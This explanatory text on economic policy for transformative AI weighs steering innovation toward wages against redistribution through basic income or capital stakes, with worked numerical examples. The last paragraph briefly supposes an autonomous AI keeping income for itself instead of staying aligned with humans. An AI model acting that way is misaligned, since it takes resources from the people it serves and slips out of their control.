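Steering innovation to raise wages also becomes less useful if AI replaces most labour. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering grow at first as labour loses value, but shrink after a critical point, when policy should rely more on redistribution. Suppose a worker with γ = 2 receives a basic income of 10 on top of her wage. A 10 percent wage rise is worth about twice as much to her at a wage of 10 as at a wage of 60, because she is poorer. At a wage of 1 it is worth a third less than at 60, because her wage is such a small part of her income that the rise adds little.

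In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider an economy in which AI can perform every essential task. They expect physical capital, mainly computing hardware and robots, to become the bottleneck and to earn nearly all income. Ownership of capital is already concentrated. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, the US scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour giving everyone a stake in capital, or funding a basic income by taxing it.

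Suppose AI triples national income from 100 to 300 while wages fall from 60 to 6. Steering innovation to raise wages by a tenth would have given workers an extra 6 before this change, but would give them only 0.6 after it. A 5 percent tax on the 294 of non-wage income would raise 14.7. If foreigners own four-fifths of the capital and the country can't tax them, the same tax would raise only 2.9. Most countries don't host a leading AI developer, so being unable to tax foreign owners matters more to them than the choice between a basic income and a capital stake.

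In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering AI now while building the institutions for redistribution. One proposal is a small universal income that grows automatically with income from sources other than labour. The effect of steering depends on timing. If new incentives take ten years to change what developers build and AI replaces most work within five, steering will do little for wages, and workers will depend on transfers that governments had five years to prepare.

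Growiec and colleagues assume that the AI remains aligned with humans. They point out that if an autonomous AI keeps income for itself, a country's inhabitants lose that income just as they would if it went to foreign owners. A tax on capital can share out the gains only if people still control the machines that produce them.
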